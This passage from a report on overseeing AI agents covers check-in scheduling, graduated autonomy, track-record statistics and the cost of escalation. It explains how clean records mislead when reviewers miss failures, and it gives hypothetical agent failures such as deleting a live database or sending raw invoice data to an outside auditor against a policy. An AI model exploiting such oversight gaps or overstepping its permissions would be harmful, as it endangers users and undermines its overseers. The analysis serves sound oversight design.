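In a long task, the timing of a check-in also affects how far a mistake can spread. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Most checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

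The researchers turned this sequence into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end is:

- the time to confirm step j,
- plus, if every step was right, the expected time from j to the end,
- plus, if the first error was at step m, the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, explain the correction and redo steps m to j, and then the expected time from step m − 1 to the end.

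The formula weights each outcome by its probability. The software works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

For example, suppose a task has eight steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing a step takes 10. The table gives the expected time for checks and repairs, excluding the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections.

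| When the user checks | Expected time for checks and repairs |
|---|---|
| After every step | 100 seconds |
| After every second step | 66 seconds |
| After steps four and eight | 57 seconds |
| At the end | 68 seconds |

Checking every step wastes time on confirmations, while checking once at the end wastes it on redoing steps built on an early mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The schedule reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but when the error came late, the extra checks made the task about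 4.5% slower.

Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, a far higher rate than in most work with agents. The experiment also compared the schedule with only one alternative. The researchers tested others in simulation, where checking at random points took at least slightly longer than following the model's schedule in all three types of task.

The formula assumes that the user always recognises a mistake. In the paper's preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. If the user wrongly confirms a step, the formula counts all earlier steps as verified, and nobody checks them again.

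The formula counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step. This works for a shopping cart before payment, but an agent cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person. Under the formula, a more accurate agent gets fewer checks, however much harm its remaining errors could do. In a 16-step task, an agent that gets 70% of steps right is checked at nearly every step, and one that gets 99% right is checked once, at the end. If the one error left in a hundred steps is deleting a live database, a check at the end comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the formula and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

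### Graduated autonomy

All of these models need an estimate of how often the agent fails. The Singapore recommendations in the first section would make that estimate part of the rules by requiring fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable, which they call graduated autonomy.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes increasing an agent's autonomy separately for each skill. At first a person reviews everything the agent produces. Later a person approves outputs before they have effects outside the system, and finally the agent works alone and a person handles exceptions. Promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of a fixed number of consecutive outputs that a person had to correct. The proposal also calls for a record of a person's explicit authorisation. *Soei* (2026) describes similar levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent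 loses its level automatically if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade.

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this record is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 trials without a failure, the agent could still plausibly fail 3% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

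In the first section, an attentive reviewer stopped being worth the cost once fewer than one action in 1,800 was harmful. Showing that an agent is that safe takes 5,400 actions with no harmful ones, and reviewing them at $1 a question costs $5,400. In general, review costs more than it saves when the failure rate is below c/(d × L), where c is the cost of a question, d the catch rate and L the loss from a failure. Showing that the rate is that low takes 3 × d × L/c trials without a failure, at a cost of c each, so the total is 3 × d × L, whatever a question costs. For a reviewer who catches 90% of failures, that is 2.7 times the loss the check was meant to prevent. If the loss is $2 million and a question costs $1, the operator would need 5.4 million actions without a failure and would spend $5.4 million reviewing them. Few operators would wait that long, even though the reviews would also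 prevent some losses if the agent turned out to be unsafe.

Repeated testing weakens the evidence that a clean batch provides. An agent that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If the operator tests it on a new batch of 100 every week and promotes it after its first clean batch, the agent has a 62% chance of being promoted within 20 weeks.

### When a clean record misleads

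The bound of 3/n also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the reviewer catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If a reviewer catches 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's average tester did, 3,000 approvals without an objection would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 136, instead of one in 1,000. A rule based on corrections can therefore promote an agent because its reviewer has stopped reading. If the reviewers in the study by Yu and colleagues approved more code out of habit, their inattention would have lowered the correction rate and made the agents appear to improve.

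Rare but severe failures are the hardest to rule out. An agent that would destroy a database once in 100,000 actions has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 actions without destroying one. Its record would then look the same as that of an agent that would never do it.

Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 clean actions came from 30 projects, with 100 nearly identical actions in each. If the agent would succeed or fail on a whole project at once, it has passed only 30 independent trials, and its failure rate could still be 10%. Similarly, thousands of robotaxi crossings at dark traffic signals on different days do not test what happens when hundreds of robotaxis ask for help in the same hour.

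An agent's record may not predict how it will perform in new conditions, because the record covers only the conditions in which the agent earned it. If 1% of next year's actions are of a new kind, the agent might fail at all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1% even after a million clean trials. Familiar actions can also cause a failure when they are combined in a new way. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that may send files to an outside auditor, but only if they contain just summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and sends it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and a perfect record of sending files to the auditor would not have revealed the danger.

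Replacing the underlying model makes part of an agent's record obsolete. An agent that takes 50 actions a day needs two months to complete 3,000, and the operator may have installed a new version by then. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends repeated evaluation, because reliability can decline unnoticed as real conditions diverge from those in the tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes limiting each claim of reliability to particular types of action, particular conditions and a set period, and listing the changes that would invalidate it.

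An operator can also keep auditing an agent's actions after it relaxes approvals. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person examines a random 5% of them, the operator will have 3,000 audited actions after 60 days. The audits would show a rising failure rate, though they would not stop a harmful action. The operator can also relax approvals for routine actions but still require them where a single failure would be very damaging, since no realistic track record could justify dropping them there.

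### The safest rate and the cheapest rate

The models include little about who bears the loss. Zhou and colleagues minimise the user's time. Wang and colleagues count delay, searches and the manager's attention, all of which fall on the organisation that runs the agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity* includes catastrophes but does not specify whether the operator or a stranger suffers them.

The sorting guard example shows how much this matters. The next table uses the figures from the first section (one harmful action in 1,000, a $2,000 loss and $1 per question).

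| What the decision-maker wants | Share of actions escalated | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The least harm, whatever it costs | 57% | 45% |
| The lowest total cost, paying for all of the harm | 37% | 41% |
| The lowest total cost, paying for half of the harm | 21% | 29% |
| The lowest total cost, paying for a quarter of the harm | 0% | 0% |

The rate of asking that costs an operator least is below the safest rate, even if the operator pays for all of the harm, because near the safest rate another question prevents almost no harm but still costs a dollar. An operator that pays for a quarter of the harm asks no questions, because even a question about the riskiest action saves it at most $0.90.

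Users who would bear most of the harm themselves may also choose the rate of check-ins that takes the least effort. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users who turned off every prompt accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Their own files were usually at stake, so they had at least some reason to weigh the danger, whereas a robotaxi company that reduces its remote staff is mostly deciding how much risk other people will bear.

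Removing a reviewer also removes a person who could be penalised for a bad decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations control their staff partly through the threat of dismissal, lost reputation or legal liability, and that agents do not face penalties in the same way. Once an agent makes the decision, any such pressure has to fall on the company.

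Staffing already affects how often some agents ask a person. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, the restaurant booking company, uses customer service agents whose escalation thresholds can change when staff are short. Fewer escalations might protect tired staff from overload, or might just leave more customers without help. In the example, reducing escalation from 100% to 57% raises the share of dangerous actions caught from 30% to 45%, but reducing it further to 21% lowers the share to 29%. An operator could justify either cut by saying its reviewers were tired. To find out which cut made the system safer, the operator would have to plant known errors at several workloads and count how many its reviewers caught.
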